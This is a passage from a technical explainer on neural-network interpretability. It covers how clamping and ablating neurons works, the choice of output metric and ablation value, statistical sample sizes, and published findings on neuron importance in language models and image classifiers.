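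All of this concerns input neurons. An ordinary network has no arrows between its inputs, so clamping one leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts income from education, job role and socioeconomic status. Education affects people's job roles in the world, but setting the network's education input does not change its job-role input.

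Hidden neurons in the same layer also have no arrows between them, so clamping one leaves the others at the values the input gives them. The shortcut therefore also works for hidden neurons, using the means and covariances of the layer's recorded activations, as long as the input reaches later layers only through that layer. The researcher must also choose a range for the averaged baseline, because a hidden activation, unlike a pixel, has no built-in limits. The average causal effect is a total effect rather than a direct one, since it counts every route through downstream neurons.

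The shortcut can fail for ReLU networks because it assumes a smooth network, and ReLU networks have corners. When h2 is clamped to 0.6 in Network A, the mean of h1 is 1, so the output at the layer's average state is ReLU(1 − 1.2) = 0. The second derivative there is also 0, so the estimated mean output is 0. The true mean is 0.2, because the input (1, 1) still produces an output of 0.8.

### Which output to measure

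So far y has been the network's only output. A classifier or language model has many outputs, and a researcher has to reduce them to one number. The usual candidates are:

- the logit of the correct answer, which is its score before the softmax function
- the difference between the logits of the correct answer and a chosen wrong one
- the probability of the correct answer
- the loss, which is usually minus the logarithm of that probability
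- the accuracy, which is the share of inputs the network gets right

Changes in logit, probability and log probability can give very different pictures of the same clamp. For example, a clamp that raises the correct answer's logit by 2 and leaves the other logits unchanged raises that answer's probability from 0.2% to about 1.5%, from 27% to 73%, or from 99% to 99.9%, depending on the starting probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives a more extreme case, in which going from 99% to 99.9999% takes an extra 9.22 logits but changes the probability by less than one percentage point and its logarithm by only 0.01.

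Accuracy changes only when an output crosses the threshold between answers. Suppose an output above 0.5 counts as "yes" in Network A. On the input (1, 1), clamping h2 to 0.8 raises the output from 0 to 0.4, so the answer and the accuracy stay the same. Clamping it to 0.7 raises the output to 0.6, which flips the answer. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that such measures can make real contributors look unimportant, or attribute the whole effect to whichever one happens to push the model over the threshold.

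*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes another weakness of probability as a measure, found in GPT-2 Small. Zhang and Nanda used prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had identified two attention heads that push the model away from the right name. Zhang and Nanda altered each prompt so that the model favoured the other name, then patched in one head's activation from the original prompt. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

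In the altered runs, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. One of the two harmful heads scored −0.022, which did not reach the cut-off of about −0.027, so the probability measure missed it. The logit difference detected both heads. When the researchers replaced all the names in the prompt, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and the probability measure missed both heads.

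Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures disagree. A neuron that raises the scores of all names equally doesn't change the logit difference, which is useful if the question is how the model picks the right name. But if the altered prompt makes the model favour the wrong answer, any patch that damages the model enough to flatten its predictions will also improve the logit difference, because it lowers the wrong answer's score and narrows the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the individual logits as well. They also mention KL divergence, which measures changes across all of the model's output probabilities, including many that have nothing to do with the task.

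Researchers who compare neurons must also decide whether to adjust for the size of the intervention, because setting a very active neuron to zero changes the network's state more than setting a less active one to zero. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) examines this for the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Removing a feature caused a median change of 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features and 14.76 for the most common tenth.

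The study compared the rarest features with a matched control set. The rarest features had 0.68 times the control set's effect in raw KL divergence, but 1.69 times its effect per unit of change. Both differences were statistically significant. The raw effect better measures what the model loses without a feature, while the effect per unit of change shows how sensitive the model is to it.

### What an average can hide

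The clamp do(h2 = 0.5) turns Network A's "exclusive or" into "and", which makes three of the four answers wrong. The mean output falls only from 1/2 to 1/4, because the output drops by 1 on two inputs and rises by 1 on another. If (1, 1) came up twice as often as each of (0, 1) and (1, 0), these changes would cancel and the average effect would be zero. Measuring accuracy or the mean absolute change in output avoids this cancellation.

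An average can also understate an effect that occurs on only a few inputs. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names. Removing one lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer and had essentially no effect on other prompts. If a name were the answer in a tenth of the prompts, the overall average would be about 0.07. Removing fifteen such features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 98.4%, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy could easily have dismissed them.

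Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue for averaging because effects vary between inputs. In their example, the output is x1·x2 and the input is (5, 1000). Raising x1 by one adds 1,000 to the output, while raising x2 by one adds 5. They regard this difference as a bias caused by the value of the other variable, but x1 does have the larger effect per unit on that input. Averaging measures the effect across a range of inputs and doesn't correct the effects measured on individual ones.

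In language models, the variation is large. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed exact effects for every connection in GPT-2 Small on the task with the two names. The effects varied so much between prompts of the same kind that they describe a component's importance as a random variable, not a fixed property.

Some of this variation is systematic. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested whether GPT-2 Small uses the same connections for subject-verb agreement when the wording of the prompt changes. The prompt templates fell into two groups. The important connections overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between the groups. An average over all the templates would mix two mechanisms, and the model might not use that mixture on any prompt. Reporting effects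 separately for each kind of input avoids this problem, but only for the kinds the researcher has thought of.

### How many runs are enough?

The means for Network A are exact because it has only four inputs. A language model has far too many possible prompts to try them all, so researchers estimate the mean from a sample. Asiaee proposes that they first state exactly what they are estimating:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

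D is the distribution of inputs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and Y is the score for one run, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the experiment always applies the same clamp, Π assigns that clamp probability 1. If the experiment picks neurons or values at random, Π gives the probabilities of the possible clamps.

For patching, Asiaee's score is the fraction of the original behaviour that the patch restores, with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. This keeps outliers from dominating the mean, but it also gives a harmful patch the same score as one with no effect, so the score can't be used to find components like the two harmful heads.

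If the researcher fixes the number of independent runs n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample mean lies within ε of θ as long as

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.05, log(40) is 3.689, and dividing by 0.005 gives 737.8, so 738 runs are enough, regardless of the size of the network. Halving ε to 0.025 raises the number to 2,952. The difference between two clamps can lie between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide, so estimating it to within 0.05 also takes 2,952 inputs, each run with both clamps.

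The guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. A 95% interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true value at a number of runs fixed in advance. Checking after 100, 200 and 300 runs creates three chances to miss, and stopping when the result looks good tends to select the misses. The total risk grows with every check, but it is less than the sum of the separate risks because the checks share data.

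Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The simplest version allows an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) at step n, and these probabilities add up to δ over all n. The resulting intervals are wider. After 738 runs, the interval extends about 0.11 on either side of the estimate, instead of 0.05.

A more efficient version tests each candidate mean m with an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the scores will not average m. If m is the true mean, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the researcher can reject any m for which the gambler reaches 20. When the scores vary little, the researcher can reject wrong candidates quickly.

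Asiaee tested both versions on a handwritten-digit classifier with 512 neurons in its second hidden layer, and on simplified copies that kept only some of those neurons. Each trial took two images, swapped some activations between them, and checked whether the original and the copy still gave the same answer. One copy with 256 neurons agreed with the original 99% of the time when each retained neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped. Showing that its agreement was at least 90% took 64 trials with the betting method and 1,141 with Hoeffding's. Raising the swap probability to 50% tested a different claim about the same copies, and none of them reached 90% agreement.

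The second experiment patched sets of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, again on the task with the two names. After 2,000 runs, the sets had restored an average of 95.9% to 97.2% of the original behaviour, depending on the set. The Hoeffding intervals extended about 7 percentage points either side of these averages, too wide to rank the sets, while the betting intervals extended about 0.5. For the set of 13 heads, the betting method needed 102 runs to establish at least 90% recovery, and Hoeffding's needed 1,875.

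To test the guarantee, Asiaee simulated a researcher who checked the digit classifier's results every ten samples and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. Over 500 repetitions, the 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

Searching many neurons for the largest effect creates a similar problem, because some will look important by chance. Asiaee's simplest correction divides δ by the number of neurons. With 512 neurons and ε = δ = 0.05, the fixed-sample bound rises from 738 runs per neuron to 1,986.

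## Which value should the neuron be clamped to?

Whether a neuron looks important can depend on the clamp value. In Network B, clamping h2 to 0.5 changes the output on (1, 1), but clamping it to 0 does not. Researchers can try many values to get the whole response curve, but they often want a single measure of how much the network loses without the neuron. For that, they need a value that represents the neuron's absence. No value does this automatically, because the next layer always receives some number and processes it like any other.

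### Five kinds of ablation

Ablation means replacing a neuron's value in order to remove the information it carries about the input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the established methods with one of their own, optimal ablation. Write h(x) for the neuron's normal value on the input x, y(x) for the normal output, and y(x, c) for the output with the neuron clamped to c. The main choices are then:

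| Ablation | Value of c on input x | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the neuron sends no signal? |
| Mean | E[h(X)] | What happens if the neuron sends its average signal on every input? |
| Resample | h(x′), with x′ drawn at random | What happens if the signal comes from an unrelated input? |
| Counterfactual | h(π(x)), with π(x) a matched variant of x | Does the output depend on how the neuron responds to the difference between x and π(x)? |
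| Optimal | the c that minimises E[L(y(X, c), y(X))] | How well can the rest of the network do without information from the neuron? |

The loss L measures how far the altered output is from the network's normal output, so a clamp that corrects a mistake still increases L.

Zero ablation is the simplest method because it requires no data. Zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU neuron that is usually inactive, but it is a strong and unusual signal from a neuron that normally outputs about 5.

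The result of mean ablation depends on which inputs are averaged. An average over the prompts of one task preserves whatever those prompts have in common, while an average over general text does not. The mean can also unintentionally preserve information about an individual prompt. Li and Janson averaged separately at each token position, but their prompts varied in length. If only one prompt reaches a position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation. They avoided this by pooling all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

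Resample and counterfactual ablation are both forms of patching, since both use the neuron's value on another input. In counterfactual ablation, that input is chosen to differ from the original in one respect. For example, one standard task uses prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", which the model should complete with a later year. The counterfactual prompt changes the first year to one ending in 01, so that any completion is equally valid. Li and Janson point out that someone has to devise such a pairing for every task, and that some behaviours may not have a good one.

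In Network A, the result depends on how π pairs inputs with counterfactuals. If π swaps x1 and x2, h2 has the same value on an input and its counterfactual, so no output changes. If π flips x2, the outputs for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) become 0, 1, 0 and 2, and two of the four are wrong. So h2 carries information about x2 but not about the order of the inputs.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a value can damage the output. Deletion removes information about the input that later neurons would have used. Spoofing inserts information that is false or inconsistent with the other neurons' values.

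They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, x and x′, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. The classifier normally gives the right label a probability of 1. If the component's information were missing, a reasonable prediction would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from x′ while running the classifier on x, this replaces the true information with false information, so the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

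The false information can also be a combination of values that no input would produce. When the experimenter clamps h2 to 0 on the input (1, 1), h1 is still 2, which normally happens only when both inputs are on, but h2 is normally 0 only when at most one is on. Network A then outputs 2, although its output never exceeds 1 without clamping.

A clamp can create an unnatural state without spoofing. On the input (0, 0), clamping h2 to 0.25 creates a state that no input produces, but p stays at 0 and the output is correct. A natural state can also contain false information. Suppose the experimenter runs Network A on (1, 1) but sets both h1 and h2 to their values on (0, 1). The resulting state, (1, 0), is natural, but the network gives the answer for (0, 1) instead of (1, 1).

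Li and Janson observe that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any change to that neuron alone takes the network off-distribution. They argue for judging a replacement value by its effect on later computation rather than by whether it leaves the network in a natural state.

Training a network with dropout, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero, can make zero a neutral value because later neurons can learn to treat it as missing information. Zero ablation measures deletion well in such a network, according to Li and Janson, but dropout also tends to spread each computation over many neurons, which makes any one neuron's contribution harder to locate. Retraining an existing network with dropout would also produce a different network from the one the researcher set out to explain.

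### Why the best constant gives the smallest loss

In a total ablation, as Li and Janson define it, the replacement value is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean and optimal ablation are total because their replacement values are constants, and resample ablation is total because the resampled input is drawn independently of x. In a partial ablation, the replacement may depend on the input. Counterfactual ablation is partial because π(x) is built from x. Adding random noise to a neuron's value is also partial because the sum still includes the original value.

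The difference shows up in their experiment with factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding strong noise to the vectors that represent the subject (the Eiffel Tower in this example) lowered this to 12.3%. Replacing those vectors with a learned constant lowered it to 8.7%, which suggests that the noise had left some usable information.

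Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a smaller expected loss than optimal ablation. Let g(c) be the expected loss when the neuron is held at the constant c:

g(c) = E[L(y(X, c), y(X))]

Now take any total ablation, and let C be its replacement value, which may be random. Because C is independent of the input, the inputs have the same distribution whichever value C takes. The expected loss given C = c is therefore g(c), and the overall expected loss is the average of these values, E[g(C)]. An average can't be smaller than the smallest value that goes into it, so

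g(c\*) ≤ E[g(C)]

where c\* is the constant with the smallest loss.

The proof fails for partial ablations because the inputs that receive one value of C may differ systematically from those that receive another. In Network A, the counterfactual that swaps x1 and x2 has a loss of 0, which no constant can achieve.

Li and Janson attribute the extra loss from another total ablation, compared with the best constant, entirely to spoofing. Both methods withhold all of the neuron's information about the input, so deletion can't explain the difference. The loss under the best constant may still include some spoofing, because no constant is neutral if every possible value of the neuron strongly suggests a particular kind of input.

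### The best constant and the most natural state

The table compares the methods on Network A. The four binary inputs are equally common, and the loss is the squared difference between the altered output and the normal one. The normal outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The last column gives the number of inputs for which the pair (h1, h2) is not a natural state.

| Ablation of h2 | Value | Outputs | Mean squared error | Unnatural states |
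|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.6875 | 4 of 4 |
| Resample | 0 or 1 | as for 0 or for 1 | 0.875 | 1.5 of 4 on average |
| Optimal | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 3 of 4 |

Resampling draws 0 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so its loss is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.875. This is the average from the proof, and it is higher than the best constant's loss of 0.5.

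Zero ablation has the largest loss and the fewest unnatural states. It agrees with the unaltered network on three inputs, but on the fourth its output is off by 2, a squared error of 4. The best constant makes a smaller error on two inputs but creates an unnatural state on three. Minimising the loss and keeping the network close to natural states are therefore different aims, and a researcher has to decide which matters for the question at hand.

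The best constant isn't unique in this case. Any value of 1 or more keeps p at zero on every input, so clamping h2 to 1,000 does as well as clamping it to 1. Li and Janson guard against one version of this problem. An attention head can write only to certain directions in the residual stream, so they choose constants that keep the replacement within those directions.

The mean would be the best constant if the network were linear. Without the ReLU in p, clamping h2 to c would give an output of h1 − 2c and an error of 2(h2 − c). The mean squared error is smallest when c is the mean of h2. This rule fails for the ReLU and most other nonlinear functions. Li and Janson prove the linear case more generally and describe optimal ablation as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear networks.

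No formula gives the best constant in a large network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the value in the direction that lowers the loss. This method can settle on a value that isn't the best. In Network A, the loss is 2c² + (1 − c)² for c between 0 and 0.5, and 0.5 + (1 − c)² for c between 0.5 and 1. It falls to 0.667 at c = 1/3, rises to 0.75 at c = 0.5, and then falls to 0.5 at c = 1. Gradient descent in small steps from the mean of 0.25 would end at 1/3. The loss found this way is therefore an upper limit on the lowest possible loss.

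### The comparison on GPT-2 Small

Li and Janson tested the methods on GPT-2 Small, using a task in which the model must choose the correct one of two names. They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and each of its 12 MLP blocks, which contain its ordinary hidden neurons. They measured loss as the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the ablation. For the counterfactual prompts, they replaced the names with other names chosen at random.

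| Ablation | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

If the extra loss is all spoofing, spoofing accounts for about 89% of the median component's damage from zero ablation, 67% from mean ablation and 82% from resampling. A researcher who used those losses to measure the value of the missing information would overestimate that value several times over.

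The methods also rank the components differently. Li and Janson regard counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier methods when a well-matched prompt exists, because that prompt shares most of its words with the original and so introduces fewer contradictions. Optimal ablation gives the ranking most similar to that of counterfactual ablation, and zero ablation gives the least similar.

These figures may not apply to single neurons. The optimiser can adjust all 64 numbers that a head in GPT-2 Small produces at each token position, but only one for a neuron, which leaves less room to improve on the mean.

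An optimised constant can also understate a neuron's role. In Network B, the best constant for h2 is 0, which gives a loss of exactly 0 because g replaces h2 on the input (1, 1). This result suggests that h2 is irrelevant, although the unaltered network relies on h2 and never uses g.

Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may activate mechanisms that the model didn't use before. They think a model is unlikely to have many spare mechanisms for a complex task, because the duplication would waste capacity. That is plausible, but optimising the value to lower the loss is more likely to activate a spare mechanism than fixing the value in advance.

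### Values that never change

Clamping activations to zero and clamping them to their mean can lead to opposite conclusions about the same activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, studied a few extremely large values in the residual stream. Each is one entry in the stream, not the output of a single hidden neuron.

LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, produces at most four of these values for any input. They occur in two fixed entries of the stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is around 2,500, while the median size of an activation is about 0.2. These values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 passages, the largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, whereas an activation of median size had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

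Sun and colleagues clamped these values at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run. They then measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Large values set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
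| Large values set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |

The 13-billion-parameter version behaved the same way. Clamping to zero raised its perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, while clamping to the mean left it at 4.88. Setting an equal number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the large values act as biases, constants that the model needs but that contain no information about the input. In Li and Janson's terms, there is almost no information to delete, so the collapse under zero ablation is almost entirely spoofing. Mean ablation correctly shows that the values carry no useful information about the text, but it doesn't show that the model can do without them.

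Normalisation probably explains part of the collapse. At the first token, the stream in LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 entries, and two of them, 2,557 and −1,507, are enough to give it a root mean square of about 46. Normalisation divides every entry by this root mean square. Setting the two entries to zero makes the divisor far smaller, which also changes the normalised values of the other entries.

Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on a wider range of models. They ran them with the marker that normally begins a text, which Sun and colleagues had left out by default. Their perplexities on the Wikipedia text include:

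| Model | Unaltered | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting the values to their means was nearly harmless in every model that had them. Setting them to zero had effects ranging from none to complete collapse, even within one model family. In Gemma 3, zeroing raised perplexity from 6.88 to 172 in the 4-billion-parameter version but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in the 12-billion-parameter version.

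Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would perform worse when their large activations were set to zero. Models in which these activations appear abruptly in the first layers and disappear abruptly in the last ones tended to do worse, but there were exceptions. An activation's size is therefore a poor guide to whether it can safely be clamped to zero.

### When the mean does more damage than zero

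Earlier work on image classifiers had found the reverse. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, clamped increasing numbers of units in convolutional ReLU networks. Clamping the units to their means reduced accuracy significantly more than clamping them to zero, so the researchers used zero in their remaining experiments. They also warned that clamping a unit to a value it rarely takes would probably damage performance drastically.

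That warning suggests how the two findings fit together. The large values in a language model are always far from zero and close to their mean. But many ReLU units are silent on most inputs and respond strongly to a few. Such a unit's most common value is zero, and its mean is a small positive value that it may rarely take. Clamping the unit to its mean therefore adds a small false signal on nearly every input, and these errors can add up when the experimenter clamps hundreds of units together.

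The neuron h2, for example, is 0 on three inputs and 1 on the fourth, so its mean of 0.25 is a value it never takes on these inputs. Mean ablation still had a smaller squared error than zero ablation, because squaring heavily penalises the single large error under zero ablation. With absolute error, zero ablation does better, averaging 0.5 against 0.625 for mean ablation. Resampling and clamping to 1 also average 0.5. Comparisons between ablation methods can therefore depend on the loss as well as on the neuron.

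The result of Morcos and colleagues doesn't hold for all ReLU networks either. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ran similar experiments on fully connected networks with ReLU or sigmoid neurons in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. They also used zero as their standard value, but in a few cases the networks performed slightly better when neurons were clamped to the mean.

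Another option is to clamp the neuron to its most common value, which Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) call peak ablation in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They divide the neuron's range into narrow bins and take the middle of the fullest one, which for h2 is approximately 0. The peak and the mean can be far apart when a neuron's values form two clusters, because the mean falls in the gap between them. Pochinkov and colleagues show a neuron with two clusters, neither at zero, in RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words.

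The comparison covered three language models and an image classifier, with randomly chosen neurons ablated inside the attention heads. With half of these neurons ablated, the share of next tokens that Mistral 7B predicted correctly fell from 60.1% to 51.3% when they were clamped to the peak, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. In the image classifier, the differences between the three were not statistically significant. In RoBERTa, the peak did best with half the neurons ablated, but with 90% ablated, accuracy was 6.4% with the peak, 10.5% with the mean and 11.2% with zero.

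The three constants may have performed similarly because most of the neurons' activations were distributed roughly symmetrically around zero, which makes the peak, the mean and zero nearly the same number. Unlike the neurons in Morcos and colleagues' networks, attention neurons have no ReLU to cut off negative values.

Resampling usually did much worse, reducing accuracy in Mistral to between 18% and 27%. However, Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens and text generated by another model, not from ordinary text. Values from such inputs may be unusual, so resampling from ordinary text would probably do less damage.

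### Repeating an experiment with another value

Since no value suits every neuron, researchers can repeat an experiment with a second value and see whether the conclusions hold. Li and Subramani (2026) did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a study of circuits, which are small sets of components that appear to be responsible for a behaviour. They tested five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and science questions. They used two automatic methods to select the circuits, some made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks and others of individual MLP neurons.

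The main experiments clamped every component of a circuit to zero. Li and Subramani call zero arbitrary, because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state, so they repeated the experiments with each component clamped to its mean value. They calculated this mean separately for each token position, using altered prompts for the task being tested. An altered addition prompt, for example, had different numbers.

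They compared the two versions on two measures. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of a random set of similar components, as a fraction of normal accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated than when the circuits for other tasks are. The averages were:

| Circuits | Selection method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Gap, zero | Gap, mean |
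|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | first | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and blocks | second | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | first | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | second | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The conclusions held under both kinds of ablation. Removing a circuit made of neurons hurt performance on its own task much more than removing another task's circuit did. For circuits made of heads and blocks, it made little difference which task the circuit came from.

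The accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation were less closely correlated for neurons (0.86 and 0.80 with the two selection methods) than for heads and blocks (0.97 with both). When Li and Subramani switched from zero to the mean, necessity changed most for neurons chosen by the second method in the two Llama models, falling from 0.48 to 0.39 in one and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other.

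## What have clamping experiments shown about single neurons?

Clamping one neuron to zero usually has little effect on the overall accuracy of an image classifier or language model. Researchers have therefore learned more by adding neurons to the clamped set one at a time until the network fails, and by using measures narrower than overall accuracy.

### Networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues started much of this debate with experiments on three image classifiers. The first had two hidden layers and was trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The second was an 11-layer convolutional network for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and the third was a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a much larger collection. In a convolutional network, they treated each feature map, which contains one filter's outputs at every position in the image, as a single unit. Clamping a feature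 map therefore sets a grid of numbers to zero.

They trained versions of each network on data with some or all of the labels shuffled. Shuffled labels have nothing to do with the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising. They then clamped units to zero one at a time in random order, measured accuracy on the training images at each step, and repeated this with ten different orders. Accuracy began near 100% and fell to chance once every unit was at zero. It fell faster in networks that had memorised shuffled labels, although more shuffling didn't always mean a faster fall.

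Their explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to be doing something the network needs. Adding random noise to all the units, instead of clamping some of them, also hurt the memorising networks more.

The same relationship appeared in networks trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images also withstood clamping better than the five that did worst. They also trained 192 networks with different settings and calculated the area under each network's clamping curve. This area had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images (1 would mean the two orderings were identical). A researcher could therefore use clamping on the training data to guess which network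 would generalise best, at least on a simple dataset like this one.

### Dropout is training under clamping

Dropout sets randomly chosen neurons to zero, so each training step runs the forward pass under do(h = 0) for a random set of neurons. Training lowers the loss under those clamps, which makes the network less sensitive to later clamps to zero.

Dropout protects a network against clamping to zero only up to about the number of neurons that were zeroed at once during training. In a layer of 100 neurons with a dropout rate of 0.2, training switches off about 20 neurons at a time, with a standard deviation of 4. Clamping 20 neurons to zero after training therefore recreates a common training condition, but clamping 50 creates one that practically never occurred. Even clamping 20 is not an exact match, because most software scales up the outputs of the remaining neurons during training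 and experimenters usually don't.

A network can withstand dropout by storing the same information in several neurons. With three copies and a dropout rate of 0.2, the chance of losing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance rises to 12.5% if an experimenter clamps half the neurons at random, and to 51% if they clamp 80%. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a memorising network would make just enough copies to withstand the dropout rate used in training.

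Networks trained on MNIST with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 lost little training accuracy until the fraction of clamped neurons reached the dropout rate, whether the labels were true or random. Soon after that point, the networks trained on random labels failed. Those trained on true labels kept much more of their accuracy, and the amount was similar at all three rates, so most of their robustness probably didn't come from dropout.

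Convolutional networks trained with batch normalisation were consistently more robust to clamping than those trained without it. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values using their mean and variance over a batch of training examples.

### Does a selective neuron matter more?

Researchers often try to understand a network by looking for neurons that respond to one recognisable thing. Morcos and colleagues asked whether these neurons matter more than others. They gave each unit a selectivity score:

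selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on pictures of cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues clamped units individually and compared the increase in loss on new images with each unit's selectivity score. On MNIST the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted the damage. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Selective units were also no more important than others in the ImageNet network. They concluded that explanations of a network based on its most selective units may be misleading.

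Amjad and colleagues argue that a comparison across layers can create this result. They ranked neurons by how much each one's activation revealed about the correct class, then clamped them to zero in order of rank. One of their MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons, and they averaged the results over 50 training runs. When they ranked both layers together, clamping the least informative neurons first did more damage than clamping neurons at random. Most of the least informative neurons were in the first layer. Each one revealed little about the class on its own, but the second layer depended on them.

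Ranking each layer separately reversed the result. Clamping the least informative neurons first generally did less damage than clamping in a random order, and clamping the most informative first did more.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data. Suppose two first-layer neurons have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and clamping them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively. Two second-layer neurons have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and clamping them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer the more selective neuron matters more, but across all four neurons the more selective ones tend to matter less.

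The paradox can't explain all of Morcos and colleagues' results. They also calculated the correlations within each layer of their convolutional networks, and these were negative in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 networks and close to zero in the later ones. But those networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks with batch normalisation or sigmoid neurons. How well selectivity predicts importance therefore seems to depend on the type of network and its training.

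Amjad and colleagues also show why it is hard to count the neurons that matter. The last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network had 500 neurons. They had to clamp about 250 of the most informative ones to destroy the network's ability to classify images, but 100 of those were enough for full accuracy. Because of this redundancy, they preferred cumulative clamping to testing neurons one at a time.

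### Losses that overall accuracy hides

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied to Morcos and colleagues by looking at each class separately. They removed units from two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, by setting each unit's incoming weights and bias to zero. In AlexNet, which uses ReLU units, this has the same result as clamping the activation to 0.

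One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15, but lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%. Each class makes up 1/365 of the test images, so a loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

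Removing any one unit in the last convolutional layer lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but for more than half the units, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Part of this contrast could be an artefact, because the largest drop among 365 classes, with 200 test images each, will partly reflect chance.

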